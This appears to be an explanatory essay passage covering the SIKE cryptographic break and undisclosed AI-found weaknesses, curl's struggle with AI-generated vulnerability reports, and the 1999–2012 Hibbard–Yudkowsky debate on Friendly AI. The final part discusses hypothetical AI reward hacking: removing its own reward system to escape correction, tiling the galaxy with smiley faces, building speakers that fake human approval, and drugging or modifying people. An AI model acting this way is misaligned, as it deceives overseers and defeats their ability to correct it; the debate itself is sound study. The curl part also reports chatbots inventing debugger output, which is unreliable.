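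SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, seemed to be passing this test. Its designers hoped it would withstand attacks by quantum computers. David Jao and Luca De Feo published the scheme behind it in 2011. In 2017 a team entered SIKE in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and Microsoft later offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a small version. On July 5, 2022, NIST kept SIKE as one of four candidates for further study.

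Twenty-five days later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium posted an attack with a program that carried it out. The program recovered a key for the smallest version of SIKE proposed for real use in about an hour on a single processor core. It solved Microsoft's $50,000 challenge in about six minutes. Other researchers could run the program, and SIKE's designers soon accepted that the scheme was insecure.

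A SIKE user's secret was a path of many small steps from one elliptic curve (a type of curve defined by a cubic equation) to another. The user published the curve at the end of the path. Finding the path from that curve alone is still very hard, as far as anyone has shown. But the user also had to publish where the path sent certain points, because the other computer needed that information to complete the exchange.

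Castryck and Decru used those points and a theorem Ernst Kani had published in 1997 to test whether a guess about part of the path was right. In the version that took an hour, the secret consists of 137 choices with three options each. Checking guesses a few choices at a time reduces the search from 3¹³⁷ possibilities, or about 2 × 10⁶⁵, to a few hundred tests.

The scheme had survived for 11 years, but only against the attacks people had thought to try. Kani's theorem had been in print the whole time, in a branch of geometry that few cryptographers knew well. There had also been a warning in 2017, when Christophe Petit showed that the extra points made some variants of the scheme easier to break, though his attack did not work on SIKE itself. How long a cipher has survived is therefore at best a rough guide to its security, and is of little use in predicting how it will hold up against a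 new kind of attacker.

AI models are now that new kind of attacker. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used one to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to find a better attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds, as the company described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Neither finding affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought the timing was almost ideal because the internet is now moving to new schemes and people need to know which ones to trust.

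The HAWK result was easier to check than the AES result. Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys. The AES result speeds up an attack that remains impractical, so nobody can check it by running it to the end. A Lean proof can help, but experts still have to check the theorem's statement.

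### The statement of December 5, 2026

A little over four months later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new quantum-resistant standards. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

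There is a good case for keeping secret a method that breaks widely used cryptography. A vendor can often repair a program within 90 days, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. Even Schneier, who argued for full disclosure in 2001, made an exception for critical systems that nobody could easily fix and whose failure would do serious harm.

Secrecy also leaves very few people able to check the claim. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, which referred to them in a warning on December 2. The US also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). This confirmation is much better evidence than the companies' word alone, but neither government has published anything that an outside cryptographer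 could test. The two laboratories found weaknesses separately, but they have not said whether they found the same ones, so one discovery may not confirm the other.

Outsiders cannot determine how serious the weaknesses are. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three US agencies said on December 2 that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, one of them, the National Security Agency, separately warned of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both descriptions could be accurate if, for example, a government could afford the attack but criminals could not.

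If the companies can break a cipher in practice, they could prove it without revealing how. An outside cryptographer could create a new key pair, publish only the public key, and ask them to sign a message, which should require the private key. If the weaknesses only reduce the computation an attack needs and the attack is still impractical, as with the AES result, the companies would fail this test even though their claim was true, and experts would have to read the argument itself.

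Both companies had planned to replace their own cryptography several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. This suggests they believe their results, but it doesn't help anyone else check them.

Project Zero also announces flaws before explaining them. Under a trial that Willis (2025) introduced, it publicly names the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw but withholds the technical details. Each notice gives a deadline, after which anyone can read the report and try the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI have given no date for publishing their reports.

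## The curl project's vulnerability reports, 2019 to 2026

A company such as Google can pay people to read security reports, but most open-source projects have nobody to spare for the job. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, told a conference in February 2026 that the median project has one maintainer (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). His project is better off than most because its security team had seven members in 2025.

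Curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. It began in 1996 as about 100 lines of another developer's code and now has about 180,000. No company owns it. Stenberg estimates that it runs in 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, printers, medical equipment and many other internet-connected devices.

Until late October 2026 the team kept each new report private while it decided whether the flaw was real. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg wrote that someone usually replied within an hour. The project had received almost 600 reports in a little over six years, and the team closed most of them quickly because they did not describe a security problem. According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), even a bad report occupied three or four people for about half an hour, and sometimes for as long as three hours. Only Stenberg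 worked on curl full time, and some of the others might have had just three hours a week for it.

### Paying for flaws

In April 2019 curl began offering rewards for security flaws through HackerOne, a website where companies and open-source projects receive security reports. A separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. By the time curl's bounty ended, researchers had earned more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

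In the bounty's earlier years, the team confirmed over 15 percent of reports as vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent. If three people spend half an hour each on every report, the work needed to find one real vulnerability rose from less than 10 person-hours to more than 30.

Many of the new reports came from people who had asked a chatbot to find a flaw and sent in whatever it wrote. One, in May 2025, described a "novel exploit" in curl's support for HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages. It included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. But the supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was made up. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

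Stenberg and others call such reports AI slop. It is unclear how much of the decline slop explains. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that slop made up about 20 percent of submissions. If 5 percent of all reports were sound, excluding the slop would have raised the rate only to 6.25 percent. In slides for his 2026 talk, he put the share of slop at 30 to 70 percent and noted that the exact rate was hard to assess. At 70 percent, excluding the slop would have raised the rate of sound reports to about 17 percent, so slop would account for the whole decline.

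He also thought that reports other than the obvious slop had become worse too, perhaps because people were hiding their use of AI better, and that researchers might already have found the easy flaws. The last explanation looks weak now, because the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, almost as many as in nearly seven years of the bounty.

### Remedies that failed

The team first tried to make reporters take responsibility for what they sent. It added a question to the submission form asking whether they had used AI. Reporters answered honestly three or four times and then stopped admitting it.

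Banning people did not work, because they could open a new account the next day. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report as not applicable, but new users have no reputation to lose. The team also tried public shaming. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes its warning that it would "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time. Stenberg said that shaming helped a little. However, it had little effect on newcomers who used pseudonyms, and many of the people sending slop sincerely believed they had found something.

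Several people suggested a fee. One reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 for each report and paying $20 if the flaw was real. Reporters would then lose money on average unless they were at least 50 percent sure of each report, and even in the bounty's good years the team confirmed only about one report in six. The fee would therefore have discouraged many honest reporters too. Stenberg rejected the idea for that reason and because taking payments from many countries would have made more work for the project.

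Curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports on January 31, 2026. In its official notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives" to make up problems. Curl also left HackerOne and asked people to report flaws privately on GitHub, the site that hosts its code.

The move to GitHub lasted a month before curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without paying for reports. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg lists the problems with GitHub. It emailed the full text of secret reports, gave the team no way to comment among themselves, and did not let them publish invalid reports. He considers it essential to publish reports, whether right or wrong, because curl is an open project.

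### The invented reports stop

The first signs after the bounty ended were mixed. On February 4 Stenberg posted that "turning off the bug-bounty may not make much difference". In his weekly email, *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, he wrote that the number of reports had fallen, though some slop had already reached the new inbox.

From March, reports arrived faster than ever but were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 22, 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem and that the team was confirming 15 to 16 percent of reports, a slightly higher share than before the flood of slop. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use. The table lists these figures alongside those for later policy changes.

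| Period | How curl took reports | Number of reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2024 | Privately, with payment | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Privately, with payment | About 2 a week by July, 3–4 by September | Under 5% |
| February 2026 | Privately on GitHub, unpaid | Fell | No figure |
| March–April 2026 | Privately on HackerOne, unpaid | About one every 20 hours in mid-April | 15–16% |
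| July 2026 | Closed | None accepted | None |
| First week of August 2026 | Privately on HackerOne, unpaid | 7 | 1 |
| November 2026 | Publicly on GitHub (one scan by Anthropic) | 45 | 5 (11%) |

### Payment or better models?

Within a few months, curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports, changed platforms twice, and began receiving reports from people using better AI models. The effects of these changes can't be separated using curl's own figures, but other evidence suggests that the better models had a larger effect than the other changes.

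Bounties were neither sufficient nor necessary to produce a flood of reports. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that the number of reports to those projects had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. A member of Stenberg's conference audience said that their project had never paid a bounty, but reports of the same kind had increased by 600 percent.

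Some AI-assisted work was also good before curl stopped paying. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg writes that the AI tools the team had used to examine curl led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months before May 2026. According to *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, people had used AI tools to find all three of the flaws then awaiting publication. The team confirmed one of the six reports it received that week and, according to *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, one of nine two weeks later. Two out of 15 is well above 5 percent, but with so few reports that would happen by chance about one time in six even if the true rate were still 5 percent.

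The best evidence comes from other projects. In April, Stenberg asked on social media whether their maintainers had seen the same rise in the volume and quality of reports, and people from 27 projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, git and Python, said they had. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had noticed no change may not have answered. But it is very unlikely that so many projects had all stopped paying for reports at the same time, whereas anyone reporting to them could use the new models.

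Ending payment may explain part of February's lull, although the move to GitHub could have had the same effect. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of why curl had received more junk than similar projects. But the number of reports then doubled without a bounty. In *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, he noted that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward. Curl could measure how much slop a bounty now attracts by restoring it for a few months, but the team has little reason to try.

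### Why curl cannot "ignore the slop"

Some opponents of AI told Stenberg to refuse any report that involved it. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he answered that the reports were usually accurate, though much too wordy, and that invented ones had practically disappeared since the spring. He added that ignoring a real vulnerability because of how somebody had found it would not make users safer. Some maintainers also sell support for curl and have contracts that oblige them to keep it secure.

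In 2025, signs of AI authorship would have been a useful reason to suspect a report. By October 2026 they couldn't help with triage, because every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. A ban on AI use would have rejected all of them, including the sound ones.

Accurate reports also take more work than invented ones. The team can close an invented report once someone shows it is false. When a report is accurate, the team has to decide whether the bug is a security problem and fix it. If it is a vulnerability, someone must also find out when the mistake entered the code and write an advisory. In his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) put the work at hours to days per issue. Duplicates add to the work, because several people may run the same tools on the same code and report the same flaw.

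By May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg spent nearly all his time on them, and his wife raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. A larger share of the reports was now valid, but handling them left the team even less time for other work than the false claims had.

### A month without reports

On June 15, in *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July. The team closed its HackerOne form from July 1 until the morning of August 3 and ignored reports sent by email. curl issues its own CVE numbers, so it is supposed to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg reasoned that if such a flaw came up, the organisation that supervises curl could assign the number, but it never had to.

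During the pause, maintainers rested and returned to work they had neglected, such as reviewing new features. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. One report reached his private address during the month, and he ignored it. Customers with support contracts still got help, but no worried company bought a new contract to get it.

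The team expected a backlog when the form reopened. The first report came within 30 minutes, but only seven arrived that week, and the team confirmed one of them, as Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. At the May rate, more than 33 reports would have arrived during the closure. Some would-be reporters may have given up, and others may have waited longer.

The pause took very little work as a form of triage, but it delayed or discouraged sound reports as readily as unsound ones, and the team cannot count the reports that nobody sent. Stenberg said in August that it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited, though he would be surprised if they had.

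### Assessing minor flaws in public

On October 26, curl stopped handling most vulnerability reports in private. It now asks people to post flaws they consider low or medium severity on its public GitHub page and to send only those that might be high or critical to HackerOne. Reporters who are unsure can still use HackerOne, and the team will tell them if the flaw belongs on GitHub.

A maintainer labels each new public report ASSESS. After discussion, the team changes the label to MEDIUM, LOW or NONE, where NONE means that the report describes an ordinary bug at most. Anyone can comment before the decision, and the team will reconsider it if someone objects convincingly. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help to judge reports, check fixes and find related mistakes. Researchers were already doing some of this, but too late. They would run AI tools on the fixes each time curl announced a set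 of flaws, and find what the team had missed.

Attackers can read the reports too, and they get more time to use a flaw before users have the repaired version. Stenberg accepts this drawback for minor flaws, since over 90 percent of submissions in recent years were clearly below high severity. A reporter might also post a serious flaw publicly by mistake. He thinks the risk is small because reporters almost never understate the severity of what they have found.

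The change helps only if enough capable people volunteer to share the work, because each report still requires as much work as before. After a few weeks, it was too early to tell whether enough people would volunteer.

### Forty-five claims and one serious flaw

The public system soon had a large test. In October, Anthropic had launched OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities and sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes. It uses Mythos, a model known for finding flaws, and other Claude models, according to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026). Curl enrolled at the end of the month. On November 5, it received an automated email that listed 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and the rest low, and 23 ordinary bugs.

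In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, including the one that Anthropic had rated medium. The team classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The last one had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

By one measure the scan was excellent, since 41 of the 45 reports pointed to something that needed fixing. By another it was poor, since only 11 percent of what it called vulnerabilities were vulnerabilities. The second figure is slightly unfair, because curl had recently raised its standard for a low-severity flaw and would have confirmed more of them earlier in the year. AI tools and companies had examined curl several times before, with similar results:

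| Who examined curl | Issues reported | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 | 1 within about a week |
| AISLE, August 2026 | 29 | 6 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 |

The June figures come from *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* and may have risen since. The August figures come from Fort (2026), *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, a post by the company that sells the tool, though curl itself decides which flaws get a CVE number. In total, the team confirmed 13 of 101 reports, or about 13 percent. This is close to the April rate for individual reporters, so reports from well-known laboratories were no more likely to describe a vulnerability than theirs.

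A low rate does not mean that the source is worth ignoring. On September 15 Luna Tong of Anthropic, using OSS Scanner, reported the worst flaw in curl for a long time, now called CVE-2026-92392. It works like this:

1. Someone uses curl to upload a file to a malicious server.
2. The server interrupts the upload in an unusual way. Curl ends the transfer but keeps a pointer, or stored address, to the memory it was using.
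3. The application releases that memory, and curl then reuses it for data arriving from the server.
4. Curl follows the old pointer, finds the server's data where its own used to be, and can be tricked into running it as code.

An attack would succeed only if the upload was about the right size and the attacker could predict how the victim's computer arranged its memory. The team judged such an attack extremely difficult and rated the flaw high rather than critical. It was only the third flaw to get that rating since 2021. Tong's report included a packaged copy of the whole test setup, so the team could reproduce and confirm the flaw within hours. The team moved the next release forward by two weeks and published the fix on October 14.

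Ignoring a source with an 11 percent confirmation rate would have been a serious mistake for the team. But the team also had to examine 40 false alarms in November, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed on November 18. Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the scanner kept sending such trivial findings.

Flaws can also remain after a scan finds nothing. On August 24, three weeks before Tong's report, Stenberg posted that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. AISLE sent its 29 reports within days.

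### An appeal over one dot

The team decides which flaws in curl receive a CVE number, and it has a reason to reject reports because each confirmed flaw means more work. Stenberg instead argues for restraint because curl has 30 billion installations, so each new CVE number means that security teams around the world must check whether they are affected and install the fix. Since both reasons favour rejection, it matters whether a reporter can take a case elsewhere.

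One report concerned a bug in how curl checks the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A wildcard certificate for example.com covers names such as www.example.com, but curl also accepted it for ".example.com", with nothing before the dot. No such address can exist in the internet's public naming system, so an attacker would normally need access to the victim's own computer or network settings to exploit the bug. The curl team fixed it on December 8, 2025, but decided that the risk was too small for a CVE number.

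The reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees the CVE system, and MITRE contacted curl on February 10, 2026. As Stenberg recounts in *a CVE dispute* (2026), MITRE asked for the team's reasons again on May 28 and June 15, and the team gave much the same answer each time, with a link to the same public discussion. On June 24, MITRE ruled for curl and declared the decision final.

The appeal took 134 days but required only a few emails from the team. Both sides agreed that the bug was real but disagreed about whether anyone was likely to be harmed, so running a reproducer could not have settled the dispute. In its written decision, MITRE repeated curl's argument about a local attacker and agreed with it without adding any analysis, so the decision is only modest evidence that the rejection was right.

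The possibility of an appeal has also affected how the team handles low-severity reports, even when nobody appeals. Stenberg says the team discussed dismissing all such reports but could not, because another organisation would then issue the CVE numbers.

The developers of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, have tried to avoid such arguments. One of them commented under *High-Quality Chaos* that the project now spends more time fixing minor bugs before researchers or attackers find them. Some of the bugs were more than ten years old. The project expects this to save time on rushed releases and on disputes with reporters about whether a bug counts as a vulnerability. Curl has also run AI tools on its own code, but it still receives far more reports than it can comfortably handle.

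### What Stenberg asks of a report

A project has a few overworked maintainers, but almost any number of people can search its code for flaws. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg therefore asks people who report flaws to do work that would otherwise fall to the maintainers. He does not ask who they are or how they found the flaw.

| What the claimant should do | What the team would otherwise have to do |
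|---|---|
| Check whether the documentation already describes the behaviour | Find the relevant passage and explain that the software works as intended |
| Write a first paragraph, without AI, that explains the problem and its harm in a few sentences | Work out the claim from hundreds of lines of text |
| Attach a reproducer that runs by itself | Build one, since the team needs it to confirm the flaw and test the fix |
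| Propose a patch, even an imperfect one | Start the fix from nothing |
| Name the version tested and the earliest one affected | Search through old versions before writing the advisory |
| Stay available, answer questions and check the advisory | Guess what the claimant meant |

The first item alone would have removed three of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in the Mythos report in May. Several people spent hours establishing that these three were behaviours that curl's documentation already described.

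The opening paragraph also tests the claimant's understanding of the flaw. Stenberg says that someone who cannot explain a flaw in a few sentences does not understand it well enough to report it. A claimant who does not understand the flaw could have an AI model write the paragraph, but may still struggle to answer the team's questions.

Reproducers used to be hard to build, so including one showed that a researcher had put serious effort into a report. With AI, building one now takes "just a prompt or two", Stenberg writes. A reproducer still proves that the code misbehaves, but the team can no longer use it as a sign of effort when guessing which reports matter. Anthropic attached reproducers, and often patches, to its 45 November reports, but the team still had to assess each one to decide whether the problem could harm anyone.

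## The first AI safety mailing lists and blogs, 1999 to 2012

People began arguing online about the safety of superhuman AI in the late 1990s. They could not check claims by running code, as curl's maintainers can when a report includes a reproducer, because the systems they worried about did not exist.

Participants called their goal Friendly AI, an early name for alignment. Much of the discussion centred on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who posted on all four main forums. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

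| Forum | Began | Who ran it | How it filtered posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians, a mailing list | Early 1990s | Max More, president of the Extropy Institute, with Greg Burch | Temporary topic bans; approval of newcomers from November 2000 |
| SL4, a mailing list | 2001 | Yudkowsky | Bans on members |
| Overcoming Bias, a blog | 2006 | Robin Hanson, with Yudkowsky as the other main author | Few authors, open comments |
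| LessWrong, a website | 2009 | Yudkowsky and other administrators | Readers' votes, with some deletions |

Extropians was a general list for futurists. SL4 stood for "shock level 4", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised for how startling an idea about the future is. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects his long argument with Yudkowsky about how fast AI might improve itself. LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, and by 2011 it was about a thousand times as active as SL4.

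### Crocker's Rules

People often soften criticism, or keep it to themselves, to avoid giving offence. *Crocker's Rules* (Yudkowsky, September 28, 1999) describes a remedy from Lee Daniel Crocker, a programmer on the Extropians list. Someone who adopts the rules tells everyone else that they may say anything to him and that any offence he takes is his own fault. Yudkowsky adopted the rules himself, saying it was to his advantage if people could tell him unpleasant truths quickly.

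The rules bind only the person receiving the criticism. A later wiki entry, also called *Crocker's Rules*, stresses that adopting them does not entitle anyone to insult others or oblige others to do the same.

The next day Yudkowsky added a limit to the rules. Members could not object "I am offended; therefore you should not post", but they could still object that a message did not belong on the list. He thought lists would need objections of this second kind until they had collaborative filtering, in which readers' ratings decide what other readers see. LessWrong introduced such a system ten years later, when it let readers vote on posts.

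Crocker's Rules make it easier to state an objection, but they don't help anyone decide whether the objection is right, or oblige the recipient to answer it.

### Guns, newcomers and a ban

A mailing list sends every message to every subscriber, so a few persistent people can take up everyone's time. This happened on the Extropians list in June 1999 with messages about gun rights. Burch declared guns off-topic for two weeks from June 12, blaming an "extreme number of postings" by a few members (quoted in Newstrom, 1999). Some members ignored the ban, and according to a message of June 18, More had approved a decision on how to enforce it. In *Thank you*, More (1999) admitted that the measure was imperfect and would annoy some people, but pointed out that doing nothing would annoy many too.

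This is a good example of moderation that did little harm. The moderators named the topic in advance, gave their reason, set an end date and heard appeals. Anyone with an argument to make had to wait at most a fortnight.

Yudkowsky supported the ban and wanted to go further. He wrote that as more newcomers arrived, the list needed an enforced limit on "non-novel argument about the fundamentals". He thought members should explain the basics to novices but not argue about them. The rule would have prevented a lot of repetition, but a moderator would have had to judge whether an argument was new, and an unusual argument can easily look like a badly stated old one.

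In November 2000, the Extropians mailing list began requiring newcomers to be approved before joining, to keep out troublemakers. Yudkowsky predicted that this would kill the list, and he objected to asking people for their physical addresses. He proposed that moderators instead read each newcomer's first five messages before sending them out. This would have taken more work, but moderators would have judged newcomers by what they wrote instead of who they were. LessWrong later adopted a similar check.

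The best-known case on SL4 involved Richard Loosemore, a member who had been arguing with Yudkowsky about how to design an AI's motives. In August 2006 the two fell out over a psychology experiment. Participants read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Many choose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Loosemore suggested that people take the first option to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Yudkowsky answered that researchers had disproved this explanation many times.

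Loosemore reposted his writings to the list as *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, in at least nine parts, including Loosemore (2006). Yudkowsky banned him that month. Loosemore later said that he had been attacked for dissenting about AI, while defenders of the ban said he was banned for the way he argued. Published experiments could have settled the question about Linda, but there was nothing comparable for their disagreement about AI. After the ban, SL4's members could no longer question him about it on the list.

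### What counted as a solution

SL4's members had no agreed test for a solution to Friendly AI. The most detailed early proposal was Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which ran to more than 270 pages and which the Singularity Institute published for comment on June 15. It defined Friendly AI by outward behaviour, requiring that an AI able to make real-world plans benefit humans and not harm them. A solution could not depend on limiting the AI's intelligence or giving it false beliefs, because Yudkowsky expected such measures to fail in the long run.

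He admitted that twenty futurists would give twenty answers about which behaviour counts as friendly. Some behaviour was clearly not Friendly, such as killing everyone by turning the solar system into computing equipment to solve the Riemann hypothesis. But he wrote that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. A reviewer could not have used this standard, because if the AI did something its programmers thought was wrong, either they or the AI could be mistaken.

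A claimed solution was a design in prose, without code or a mathematical definition of success. In May 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, complained in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that the institute's recommendations relied on words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" without defining them. He also objected that nobody could work out what the institute meant by friendliness until an AI was already superintelligent, and that the institute had neglected politics. He argued that companies and governments would own the most powerful AIs and could interpret the undefined words however they liked.

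### Hibbard's proposal and the tiny mannequins

Hibbard had published his own proposal in 2001. It had two steps:

1. Build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language.
2. Make the result the fixed, inborn values of a more intelligent machine, so that human happiness rewards its behaviour and human unhappiness punishes it.

The second step uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat whatever brings it reward. The machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, so that it would not act only on their present happiness.

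Yudkowsky made his first objection on SL4 in December 2002. An AI judges possible futures by its current goals, and Hibbard's reward system exists to change those goals. An AI with changed goals would do less to achieve the current ones, so Yudkowsky argued that the AI would remove the reward system as soon as it could rewrite its own program, and that human unhappiness could then no longer correct it. Hibbard replied that a sound design would include a model of the world, which the AI would use to work out which past actions had led to later rewards. Yudkowsky said he had already assumed such a model and that it made no difference.

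In his second objection, in May 2003, he argued that if an AI's goal is to produce happy human faces, voices and bodies, a drug that makes everyone euphoric would satisfy it. So would quintillions of microscopic mannequins with happy expressions. The AI would appear to work well until it had the power to replace people, and by then nobody could stop it.

Hibbard answered that this described a crude machine reacting to immediate signals. He argued that an intelligent machine would learn that human happiness depends on family, freedom, friends and meaningful work, much as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recorder. But Hibbard already cared about his wife, and the question was whether the AI would care about people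 in the same way.

### Telling things apart and classifying them

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of failure. Instead of mannequins, the AI would now spread "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" across the galaxy. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page summarising his side, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory because it supposed an AI clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a smiley face from a human face.

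On June 12 Yudkowsky agreed that the AI could tell the two apart, and explained why that would not help. Telling two pictures apart requires only the pictures. Deciding which ones count as happiness requires a rule, and the pictures do not contain the rule. In his example, the AI trains on 15 items. Three are human smiles, labelled as good, and the other 12 are dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled as bad. Later it meets 18 new items, including two human smiles and three tiny smiley faces. At least two rules fit the training data:

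| Rule the AI might have learned | Training items it labels correctly | New items it counts as good |
|---|---|---|
| A smiling person | 15 of 15 | 2 human smiles |
| Anything shaped like a smile | 15 of 15 | 2 human smiles and 3 smiley faces |

These are two of the 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to label the 18 new items as good or bad, all of which are consistent with the training labels. Greater intelligence does not remove the ambiguity, because the AI could understand which rule its programmers meant and still follow another.

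People also would not correct the mistake in time. As Yudkowsky had explained on June 6, a young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody tells it that they don't count as smiles. Once it can make them, a galaxy full of them would far outweigh the frowns of a few billion people.

By then Hibbard had a newer design, from 2004, in which the AI would keep learning what happiness is and would be rewarded when people agreed that it had the right answer. Yudkowsky adapted his counterexample to this design, saying the AI could build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" On June 15 Hibbard replied that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn how people classify things, and people agree that a smiley face is not a human. This is a reasonable answer to the smiley faces, but it doesn't address the speakers, because an AI that can manufacture agreement doesn't need people to agree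 with it.

Yudkowsky gave a specific counterexample: he named an outcome that would satisfy the stated goal, explained how training could produce it, and revised his objection when the proposal changed. His objection was still weaker than Elliot Kearsley's to the short proof of Fermat's theorem, because anyone could check Kearsley's with the numbers 3, 4 and 5. Yudkowsky had shown that Hibbard's design allowed a disaster, but not that an AI built that way would learn the wrong rule, and in 2006 nobody could build one to find out. He went well beyond his evidence in 2003 when he called Hibbard's architecture "invariably fatal".

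Hibbard wanted a harder test. On June 7, 2006, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky either to prove that reinforcement learning must fail in general or to attack a strong version of it, and he listed what a strong version would include:

- The AI recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning as people change.
- It counts a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it gains nothing by killing unhappy people.
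- It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason simply to increase or reduce their number.
- It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness.
- It models what makes each person happy in the long term.
- It models how people's dealings with one another affect their happiness.

This was the closest either man came to stating a problem both could work on. Yudkowsky compared it to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic* and said he had other work to do. But he suggested replacing "recognises" with "classifies in the same way humans do", and Hibbard agreed that this was better, a small concession that put the disputed step into the specification.

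### What each of them changed

Hibbard gave up the fixed values of his 2001 design in June 2006, though he was not sure they would lead to disaster. Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) wrote that the design had a more serious error, because the AI would earn more reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. His later versions had the same problem, and nothing in his 2006 list would have prevented it. He described it as an instance of a general problem that the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had written about, and said it made the smiley-face argument moot.

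The error is very close to the half of Yudkowsky's 2003 objection that both men later neglected, because drugging people into euphoria is one way to make them easy to satisfy. If they had pursued the drug example instead of the mannequins, Hibbard might have found the flaw nine years earlier. He remained generally optimistic, and in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* he still thought that machines much more intelligent than people could learn human values.

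Yudkowsky rejected more of his own work than Hibbard did. In June 2006 he wrote that *Creating Friendly AI* was a legitimate example of what not to do. A week later he said he could not think of any positive proposal in it that was correct, except perhaps a section that rederived a standard result. He thought some of its criticisms of other methods still held, because "it is far easier to say what is wrong than what is right."

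In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote on Overcoming Bias that for six years he had failed to let what he learned change his plans. In late 2002 he finally realised that he did not know how to build a Friendly AI and would have to stop and say so. By his own account he found the problem himself, so the case provides little evidence of how well the forums reviewed his work. The change was not immediately visible to others, since he was still recommending *Creating Friendly AI* to Hibbard on December 12, 2002.

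One dissatisfied reader of the 2008 post asked for at least a formal definition of "Friendly". Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, commented that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important, and would take so long that somebody else would build a powerful AI first. Yudkowsky replied that he had already found basic problems that looked fatal, and that other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding them.

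### Tool AI

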